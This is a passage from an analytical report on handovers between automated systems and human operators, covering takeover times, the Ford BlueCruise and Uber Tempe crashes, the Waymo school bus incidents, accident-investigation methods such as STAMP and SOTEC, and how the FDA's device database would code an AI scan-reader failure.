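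Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on such handovers. They count takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake. In one analysis they cite, covering 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The budgets that drivers get vary just as much:

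| Measurement | Seconds | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 2.72 | 83 m |
| Slowest study mean | 19.79 | 605 m |
| Warning before two test cars left their lane | 0.47 and 0.56 | 14 and 17 m |
| Budget in a simulator with a crash ahead | 7 | 214 m |
| Budget in a simulator where drivers could sleep | 30 | 917 m |

The lane warnings come from *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, the seven-second budget from *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), and the 30-second budget from *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*.

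Suppose a car is heading for a stopped lorry and the alarm sounds five seconds, or 153 metres, before impact. A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to respond travels 83 metres before braking. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 67 metres, so the car stops about 3 metres short. A driver who takes four seconds to respond and brakes equally hard hits the lorry at about 80 km/h.

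The paper on lane warnings describes 2.72 seconds as the minimum generally considered necessary for a safe takeover. But that figure is an average, and many drivers need longer, some of them much longer, according to Liang and colleagues. Designers who plan for the mean will therefore leave some drivers with too little time. Allowing much more time can also cause problems, since drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. The review proposes that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. This seems sensible, but a wrong prediction could also make the handover fail.

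A driver who has taken over may not yet have the situation under control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that needed constant supervision. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the minimum came about 1.2 seconds after the switch, on average. A car's log can therefore record the driver as in control a second or more before the driver's braking has had much effect. These results do not show that the drivers made things worse, because the gap was already shrinking and nobody knows what the automation would have done.

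The safest remedy is a fallback state that does not depend on the driver. In the simulator that allowed drivers to sleep, the car came to a standstill if the driver did not take over within 30 seconds. A car whose automation switches off when the time to take over runs out gives the driver formal authority whether or not the driver has practical control.

Ships seem to have far more time, but large ones also need a long distance to stop. At 15 knots, a ship covers about 4.6 kilometres in ten minutes. A ship 300 metres long may need most of that distance, since IMO's manoeuvring standards generally allow 15 ship lengths in an emergency stopping test. Extra time also helps only if someone uses it. In the Newcastle experiment, most navigators failed to notice the drifting compass before the alarm sounded, although they had more than ten minutes.

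### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Ford's version, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) presents findings on two fatal crashes in which drivers were using BlueCruise. The report is by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules.

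In San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Honda had been in clear view for about 12 seconds. The Ford driver was using the car's screen to find a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for about one second in total, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time.

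Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E drove at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. It hit a stationary car and pushed it into a second one, and the drivers of those two cars died. If no traffic blocked her view, the Mach-E's driver could have seen the first car for about five seconds at the speed she was traveling, or for 7.9 seconds at the speed limit. She was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using her phone. Prosecutors charged her with homicide, and the case was still pending at the end of March 2026, according to Newsday.

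Neither driver braked or steered, and neither car did so automatically. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control was designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles, to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the system to reach the confidence level needed to brake in such conditions. The drivers were therefore the only safeguard likely to work.

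According to KTVZ, Ford responded that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Even if that is true, the system had a functional insufficiency, because the cars could not reliably handle a stopped vehicle at that speed in the dark.

In both cases the NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. It attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia it also cited impairment. It listed limits of Ford's system as contributing factors. In San Antonio the system could not detect and respond to the Honda, and in Philadelphia its design allowed excessive speed.

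The evidence for overreliance is indirect. The San Antonio driver knew the system well, and the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, despite two warnings. But people also stare at screens in cars without automation, and he might have done the same in one. Several studies of real driving strengthen the NTSB's case by finding that drivers do more unrelated things, and look away for longer, when partial automation is on. In the Philadelphia crash, overreliance is harder to separate from the effects of alcohol.

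Ford's driver monitoring also failed to detect some distracted driving. A camera tracked the driver's gaze, and an alert sounded after five seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. When investigators had a test driver look at a phone held on top of the steering wheel, the system recorded him as watching the road.

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates cars for buyers, sets a stricter test for its top ratings. Cars must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. Such a system would probably have given the San Antonio driver another warning, although two had already failed to hold his attention.

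The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring, no requirement to record data about partial automation and no guidelines for designing it. The NTSB had called for a monitoring standard in 2020. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024. The NTSB's new recommendations ask for the following:

- The Department of Transportation should issue design guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds that suit each system's abilities.
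- NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, should require monitoring that detects repeated short glances and phones in the line of sight. It should also require cars to record data on the automation and notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes.
- Ford should improve its monitoring in the same way, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit with it.

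NHTSA said that it would review the recommendations and that it had three investigations into BlueCruise pending, according to Shepardson.

### Automation bias

Overreliance can mean complacency or automation bias. Complacency is what psychologists usually call behavior like that of the driver in San Antonio, who hardly looked at the road. Automation bias can affect someone who is paying close attention but trusts the machine over other evidence. The NTSB notes that the terms overlap.

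The dermatology experiment described earlier offers some direct evidence of automation bias, because physicians abandoned some correct answers after seeing the AI assistant's advice. But they corrected far more wrong answers, so following the advice was a good policy on average. Boison similarly argues in the Ghana Shippers' Authority journal that automation bias does not require blind trust and can arise from a rational tendency to rely on tools that have worked before.

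Deferring to the software can be rational. Suppose the collision software gives bad advice in one encounter in 1,000 and an officer misjudges one in 50, and that their errors are independent. The software is wrong and the officer right in 0.001 × 0.98, or about 0.1 percent of encounters. The officer is wrong and the software right in 0.02 × 0.999, or about 2 percent. So when only one of them is right, it is the software about 95 percent of the time. An officer who always defers will be right far more often than one who always follows their own judgment, but will never catch the software's errors.

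Telling officers to trust their own judgement is therefore poor advice. They need independent evidence, such as a separate radar picture or a lookout who can see the fishing boat, to recognise the other 5 percent. Without that evidence, a right to override the software adds little safety.

People also miss hazards more often when hazards are rare. In laboratory work that the NTSB cites, people could pick out road hazards after less than half a second of video when half of the scenes contained one. When only 1 percent of scenes did, viewers missed 57 percent of the hazards after a brief look. Hazards are similarly rare nearly all the time for a person supervising good automation.

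Design affects how much people rely on a system. In a survey cited by the NTSB, the share of owners who were comfortable treating partial automation as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent across manufacturers. Drivers stayed more engaged with systems that let them share the steering, partly because the car wandered slightly within its lane and they could feel that the system was imperfect. Shared steering has this effect only when drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so it would not have helped the BlueCruise drivers.

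### Advice from a distance

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a vehicle driving itself. Suppose a driverless car stops behind a parked lorry and sends its camera images to a remote adviser to check whether the other lane is clear. The adviser sees an empty lane and confirms that it is. Three seconds later, as the car pulls out, a cyclist emerges from behind a van.

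The adviser cannot brake the car, and the answer was correct when it was given. Whether the car stops depends on how its developers programmed it to use the answer. If the answer overrides the car's own detection of the cyclist, the adviser is in effect controlling the manoeuvre with out-of-date information. At 30 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in three seconds. A safer design would make the answer expire quickly and never let it cancel an emergency stop.

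An adviser can also give a wrong answer to a question that the car should not have needed to ask, and it may be unclear afterwards whether the failure was the person's or the system's. (Investigators have had to consider an exchange of this kind in a school-bus event in Austin, Texas.)

A ship's remote operator may change during a voyage. In Andrews (2024), *Accountability in an autonomous era*, Ross Macfarlane of the training organisation MASSPeople describes a proposal to accredit each remote operations centre for certain ships and countries. A ship that left one centre's permitted waters would have to be handed over to another centre. The people at both centres would be far from the ship, and they would need to know exactly when the handover took effect.

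A vessel traffic service watches ships from shore and helps them pass safely through busy waters. Traditionally it gave information and advice, and the master could decline the advice unless national rules made it binding. Boison argues that because software now predicts ships' paths and sets their order in crowded ports, its recommendations can have the practical force of instructions even when the port calls them advice. He cites no accident in which this happened, but the mechanism is plausible.

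Suppose a ship's master receives an instruction from a port's software to enter a narrow channel at 10:40, ten minutes behind another ship. The master would prefer to wait for better visibility and is free to do so until the ship reaches the entrance. Once inside, with a third ship ten minutes behind, the master can slow down but cannot turn round or leave the queue. The traffic service also knows about ships beyond the next bend that the master cannot see. The master keeps formal authority throughout, but much of the practical control has moved ashore.

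IMO's standard radio phrases allow a shore operator to begin a message with "instruction" or "advice". The word makes the message's formal status clear, but a master who expects a long delay after refusing advice may still treat it as an order. A port could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing a new slot to any master who declines one for safety reasons. The port would also need to settle who is in charge on shore. Boison points out that one body may buy the software while harbour masters, pilots and terminal operators act on its output.

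Ryan and colleagues offer a way to find such gaps in advance. Analysts list who is responsible for each decision, action or omission, then check whether any responsibility is unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. In the port, they might ask who must stop the queue if a ship loses power. If the traffic service expects the pilot to raise the alarm and the pilot expects the software to detect the problem, nobody may act for several minutes.

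### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame falls on a human operator who had little control over the automated system. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a similar problem.

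The officer in the strait fits this description well, as would a driver who had half a second's warning before the car left its lane. The BlueCruise drivers fit it less well. The San Antonio driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds, and the driver ahead of him avoided it. The Philadelphia driver chose to drive after drinking. Ford's design made inattention easier and more dangerous, but both drivers could have prevented the deaths by doing what they had agreed to do. A useful test is whether a competent person in the same position, with the same information, could have changed the outcome in the time available.

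Good arguments still support always naming one responsible human. Macfarlane says that under current maritime law responsibility "always comes back to the master", though the code for autonomous ships has its own rules on the master's authority. In an emergency, a crew can't wait while a software company and a port negotiate over who decides. A person who must answer for the outcome also has a reason to ask awkward questions beforehand. When dozens of people have contributed to a system, each can blame someone else, which Ryan and colleagues discuss as the "problem of many hands".

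These are good reasons to have somebody in charge, but they don't justify putting all the blame on that person. Naming a master who lacks practical control can even make a ship less safe. Boison notes that masters may find it safer for their careers to follow automated advice than to override it, even when they think caution is needed.

For ships with no captain on board, Macfarlane suggests borrowing aviation's "accountable manager", who answers to regulators for a company's operations wherever an accident happens. This manager cannot steer a ship away from a fishing boat in time, but with authority over budgets and operations can refuse to buy software that nobody has tested on small boats at night, or withdraw it from the fleet after the first near miss. The officer would still be responsible for keeping a proper lookout. A company could name one person for each of these decisions, provided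 that each has the information, time and power to make it.

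## How investigators decide what caused an accident

Suppose a manager bought the collision software for the ship in the strait without asking whether anyone had tested it on small boats at night. The developers had trained it on too few examples of such boats, and the officer made the fatal turn. If any of these people had acted differently, the collision might not have happened. The investigators' method partly determines whose actions the accident report presents as the cause.

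### Chains, layers and constraints

The oldest method treats an accident as a chain of events. Investigators work backwards from the accident and look for a link whose removal would have prevented it. In the United States, the NTSB ends an investigation with a probable cause, which is its formal finding on why the accident happened, and usually adds a list of contributing factors. This method works well for establishing the sequence of events and the last moment at which someone could have acted. However, investigators using it tend to stop at the people closest to the accident, whose actions come last and are easiest to document. They can also miss long-standing conditions, because these are not events.

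The psychologist James Reason shifted attention to the organisation behind those people. In his model, a company has several layers of defence, such as barriers, back-up systems, procedures and training. Every layer has weaknesses, and an accident happens when weaknesses in all of them line up. A widely used version, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, has four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, supervision, and organisational influences. Analysts who use it find management problems that a chain of events leaves out. But every company has management problems, so analysts will find some whether or not they contributed to the accident. The levels also describe people, so a program's behaviour fits none of them well.

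Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a matter of control. A safety constraint is a condition that must always hold, for example that ships in a channel stay far enough apart to stop. Controllers, which can be people, organisations or programs, enforce the constraints by giving commands and receiving feedback. Each controller acts on its own model of the situation, and that model can be wrong. Investigators ask which constraints failed, who had to enforce them, and why each controller's commands seemed right at the time. (The method suggested earlier for finding unsafe commands in a port applies the same model before an accident.)

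STAMP is well suited to accidents in which every part worked as designed, because it directs analysts to missing feedback and to controllers that relied on each other. However, it requires much more information, including design documents and interviews with managers, and it does not rank its findings. With hindsight, analysts can easily think of constraints that nobody had a good reason to adopt before the accident.

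### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that was driving itself in a test for Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the sequence from the car's data and cameras:

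| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Path it predicted for her | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | – | – | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | Radar first detects her; car at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between both paths | |
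| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path | Software detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| about 1 | bicycle | into the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | bicycle | into the car's path | Alarm sounds; software plans to slow gradually |
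| 0.02 | – | – | Operator starts to steer; car at 39 mph |

As Herzberg walked across the road, the software kept changing its classification of her. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane and objects classified as "other" to stay still. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, its inability to predict her path was a functional insufficiency.

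Uber had also limited how the car could respond to an emergency. If avoiding a collision required very hard or very abrupt braking, the software waited one second. Uber introduced this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator got no alert that the delay had begun. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

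The lost second probably mattered less than it might seem. By the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the second began. Braking at once within the software's limits would still have meant hitting her at roughly 35 mph, because one limit made the braking force build up slowly. Uber later made that limit four times as high, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. (Both figures ignore any lag in the brakes.)

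The pedestrian could have survived if the car had slowed slightly a few seconds earlier. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Carl Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear of the car, which would have taken about half a second. The car would have arrived half a second later if it had averaged about 5 mph less over the last four seconds.

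The operator had a clear view of Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such use.

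### Three explanations of the same crash

As a chain of events, the crash leads to the operator. The NTSB gave as the probable cause her failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate mechanisms against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture.
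- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

Secondary accounts sometimes confuse the cause with the contributing factors. For example, Raji and Dobbe (2024) write in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause, but the NTSB listed the operator's failure first. This mistake doesn't undermine their broader argument that AI accidents often come from the way people and organisations use safety measures as well as from technical faults.

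It is not obvious that the operator's inattention should be named as the probable cause of the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, but other changes could have done the same. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber ran its own simulation with software from six months after the crash, which started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

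Asking what would have prevented the crash therefore doesn't single out the operator. Investigators need some other principle for choosing the probable cause, and in practice they often choose the failure of the last person who could have acted. The NTSB also did this in the BlueCruise crashes. In the Herzberg report, the software's failure to recognise her is named only in the separate findings, not in the probable cause or the contributing factors. Someone who read only the official cause would not learn that the car had detected her for more than five seconds.

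A layered analysis puts the operator's conduct in context:

| Level | What the NTSB's report contains |
|---|---|
| Unsafe act | The operator looked at her phone instead of the road |
| Preconditions | She was alone in the car, on a route she had completed 73 times in automated mode |
| Supervision | Managers rarely reviewed video from the camera that faced the operator |
| Organisation | Uber had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager |

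Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB judged that this removed a safeguard, because a second person might have spotted Herzberg or reminded the operator to watch the road.

The phone use was also foreseeable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, even though it checked the videos infrequently. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. This pattern makes it hard to blame the Tempe crash on a single bad employee. Still, the operator knew the rule, and many of her colleagues worked under the same conditions without causing a death.

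STAMP adds the software and the regulators as controllers in their own right:

| Controller | What it had to ensure | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The car slows for anyone about to enter its path | It lost her movement history and withheld braking |
| Operator | Someone takes over when the software fails | She was looking at her phone and had no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
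| Uber's managers | Operators pay attention, and a back-up exists if they don't | They rarely checked the videos, and the company had removed the second operator and disabled Volvo's braking |
| Arizona's transport department | Only companies with adequate safeguards test on its roads | It did not require an application or review a safety plan |

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies that its software could not. The software detected this emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not alert the operator for another second. Even an immediate alert would have come too late for most people, but the same design would also have withheld the warning in a slower emergency. Replacing the operator or reviewing more videos would not have corrected that design.

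Each explanation suggests a different remedy: a more attentive operator, closer supervision, or software that brakes and warns earlier. Uber eventually made changes in all three areas. When it resumed testing in December 2018, each car had two operators and a camera system that detected inattention. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's software kept an object's history when its classification changed and no longer used action suppression. The company reported no increase in false alarms at the new maximum test speed of 25 mph.

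### Macrae's SOTEC framework

Macrae, a safety researcher at Nottingham University Business School, used the Tempe crash to build a framework for AI accidents in general. He analysed 48 documents, including the NTSB's reports, Uber's safety reviews and investigative journalism, and grouped the problems they described into five kinds of risk. The framework is called SOTEC, after their initials. The examples of epistemic and cultural risk below come from the NTSB's report.

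| Kind of risk | Where it arises | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Interactions between parts of the technical and social system | Misclassification prevented a correct path prediction, which prevented early braking |
| Organisational | Management, working conditions and human factors | Uber had no safety management system |
| Technological | Capabilities and limits of the technology | Reclassification erased the movement history and so masked the hazard |
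| Epistemic | How people build knowledge of the system, or remain ignorant | Operators often met people crossing away from crosswalks, but the software was not designed to expect them |
| Cultural | Shared values, beliefs, norms and practices | Supervisors applied the drug-testing policy only sporadically |

Macrae also names recurring patterns within these kinds. One is "vigilance dependencies", functions that are safe only if a person pays attention at every moment. Another is "test permeabilities", where new versions of software reach public roads with few safety checks. Uber, for example, could put a new version on the road without requiring it to pass a defined set of track tests first.

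News reports include details that the official cause leaves out. Macrae cites reports that operators felt pressure to maximise the miles they drove, which would be a misaligned incentive in Boison's sense. This evidence is weaker than a recording from the car, since much of it comes from current and former staff. But the car's data doesn't record incentives, so investigators have to look for them elsewhere.

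SOTEC's five kinds of risk overlap considerably. Action suppression appears under structural risk because it let the danger grow, under organisational risk because the operator got no alert, and under technological risk because it made the ride smoother but less safe. Investigators who used SOTEC to count causes would therefore count this one design choice three times. The overlap is not a problem if they use SOTEC as a checklist, and it may help them notice different aspects of one decision. Macrae calls the framework provisional because he built it from a single accident.

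### The school bus in Austin

Waymo operates robotaxis with no one behind the wheel. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, learned of the incident from the media and opened a defect investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

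Waymo traced a series of such incidents to a software release it had deployed widely in mid-September. According to its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and moved off. No part had broken, and the older feature had not previously caused this behaviour. An investigator using STAMP would classify the problem as an unsafe interaction between two functions that each had a reasonable purpose.

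Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall was a software update that the company had already installed between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the problem and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

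On the morning of 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after the update, a school bus stopped on a wide street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes what followed:

1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
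3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, and the agent answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

No one was hurt. The NTSB's account reported the agent's answer and said that all aspects of the incident remained under investigation while the agency determined the probable cause. Two days later, a trade magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026), although the NTSB had not yet determined a cause and the article itself says that the agency "will determine the probable cause". In April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as ongoing. The NTSB's incident page still gave that status in September,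 and no final report appears to have come out by early December.

The agent's wrong answer should be part of any explanation of what happened, but calling it "human error" doesn't explain why the agent gave it. The agent may have seen a blurred or delayed image, misunderstood "active signals", been in a hurry, or not looked properly. The fixes for these problems would be, respectively, a better image, a clearer question, a smaller workload and more training. Until investigators know which problem occurred, Waymo has little guidance on what to change, beyond perhaps replacing the agent.

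Investigators using a layered analysis would therefore examine the agent's screen, training and supervision. Those using STAMP would also ask why one word was enough to release the car. A wrong "no" is far more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because it can send the car past children crossing the road rather than leave it waiting for a while behind a parked bus. Waymo could require stronger evidence for "no", such as a second agent's agreement, or have the car check that the stop arms were folded away before it moved. It is not yet clear what checks the car made.

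NHTSA had asked about this part of the system before the incident. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance, the criteria the software or an agent used to decide that a car could proceed, and how Waymo designs changes to the remote assistance interface. These questions concern the control of the car and remain relevant regardless of who the agent was that morning.

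The January incident may have had little to do with the recalled fault, which made cars move off to avoid obstructing a bus. The car in Austin stopped and moved off only after the agent answered. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether Waymo's remedy was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator said most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo finished the update.

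Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix. This shows that the cars kept passing stopped school buses, but not that the update made no difference, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period since then is much longer. Judging the update would require comparing the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus before and after it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but a citation depends on someone noticing the violation, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

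### The child in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) says that the child got out of a car in a queue, ran between it and the SUV in front, and entered the Waymo car's path. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, detected the child and braked but did not avoid the collision. The child reported minor injuries.

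Here the software may have responded as well as it could once the child was visible. At 17 mph, a car needs about four metres to stop, even if it brakes hard at once. An investigator who follows the chain of events might therefore conclude that the child's dash caused the collision. An investigator using STAMP would ask whether the car should already have been going more slowly beside a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time. At 10 mph, it would have needed only about a metre and a half to stop. The speed limit was 25 mph, and a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact.

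Early accounts of such accidents can also change. When NHTSA (2026) opened its own investigation, it wrote that the child had run from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's later account, which draws on video, describes a queue at a stop sign. Investigators looking into double parking might seek remedies in traffic enforcement, but a queue of parents dropping off children is normal at any school, and a robotaxi company should plan for it. The NTSB has not announced a probable cause in this case either.

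### Does a wider analysis let everyone off?

If a report attributes an accident to the operator, the software, the managers and the state, it may leave nobody responsible for fixing anything. Blaming "safety culture" is especially convenient for a company because no executive has to resign over it. Tracing the chain of events has the advantage of ending with a specific failure by a specific person.

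One answer is that investigators can explain an accident broadly and still give each remedy to somebody in particular. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that the NTSB typically addresses each recommendation to a single party and tracks whether the reply is satisfactory. (Phil Koopman is an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years.) After Tempe, it made six recommendations:

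| Addressee | What the NTSB recommended |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require companies that test automated vehicles to submit safety self-assessments, and evaluate these continuously |
| Arizona | Require applications with a plan for managing risk, and have experts review them before testing starts |
| Association of state vehicle administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt similar rules |
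| Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system |

None of the six recommendations is addressed to the operator, even though the NTSB named her failure as the probable cause. If the NTSB had addressed only that cause, it could have recommended little more than that operators put away their phones, which Uber's rules already required.

NTSB recommendations are not binding, and Koopman lists several for which the NTSB rated NHTSA's response unacceptable, including both from the Tempe investigation. Uber was more cooperative. It had started building its safety management system before the NTSB's report came out, though it expected the work to take four to five years. It agreed to sell its self-driving division about a year after the report.

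A long list of causes doesn't guarantee action, but a shorter list would not have helped much, because NHTSA knew exactly what the NTSB wanted from it. Federal law requires NHTSA's parent department to reply to the NTSB's recommendations but not to carry them out, and that would still be true if the NTSB had named NHTSA as the only cause. Deadlines might help a little, since an organisation that misses one has to explain itself, but the Tempe recommendations contain none.

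The NTSB's wider analysis also did not extend legal blame beyond the operator. The agency does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The Austin case is a more direct test of whether a broad investigation can identify someone who must act. Koopman writes that the school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and that Waymo refused. The company could also have temporarily put safety drivers in the cars. He suggests that people outside the company should help decide when a fleet has to stop. Whether or not the NTSB agrees, identifiable managers decided to keep the cars running, and they had more time to consider that decision than the agent in Michigan had to answer the question the car sent.

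## How incident reports code AI failures and what the counts show

The Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin hit nobody, so the US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles did not require the company to report the incident. Regulators investigate few events in depth and learn about most of the others from forms. What they learn depends on who must file a form, how serious an event must be to require one, and which causes the form lists.

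A hypothetical case shows how much these choices matter. A patient who has fallen moves during a hospital brain scan, which blurs the image. The technician doesn't repeat the scan, because the hospital rewards short waiting times. An AI scan reader finds no bleed and puts the patient at the back of the radiologist's queue without flagging the poor image. Its developers trained it on very few blurred scans, and nobody at the hospital has settled whether such a patient can safely wait. Four hours later a radiologist sees the bleed, and the patient survives with a permanent disability. All four of Boison's failure sources contributed.

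### How the FDA's database would record the missed bleed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the scan reader as a medical device. The agency receives more than two million reports a year of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve devices, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*. The public can read them in the MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must file reports, and doctors and patients can choose to file them.

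A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. It must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The missed bleed therefore belongs in MAUDE as an injury. If the radiologist had caught the bleed within minutes, the duty to report would depend on whether the miss was a malfunction, meaning a failure to perform as intended. A manufacturer that advertises a detection rate of 95 percent could argue that a device that misses one bleed in 20 is performing as intended.

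Reports also carry standard codes for the type of problem, in 27 broad categories. The missed bleed would probably fit them as follows:

| What happened | Failure source | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| The software found no bleed | – | output |
| The developers used few blurred scans | insufficient training | computer software |
| The software gave no sign that the image was poor | opaque algorithm | human-device interface, perhaps |
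| The technician did not repeat the scan | misaligned incentives | usage |
| The hospital rewarded short waiting times | misaligned incentives | none |
| Nobody had settled whether the patient could wait | unclear authority | none |

A reporter could still mention the waiting times in the free text, but such mentions are hard to count. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases*, a 2026 study of AI devices in several countries' databases, tried automated language analysis and found it too inaccurate. The researchers also had to pick out the relevant reports by hand, because device names have no codes for AI.

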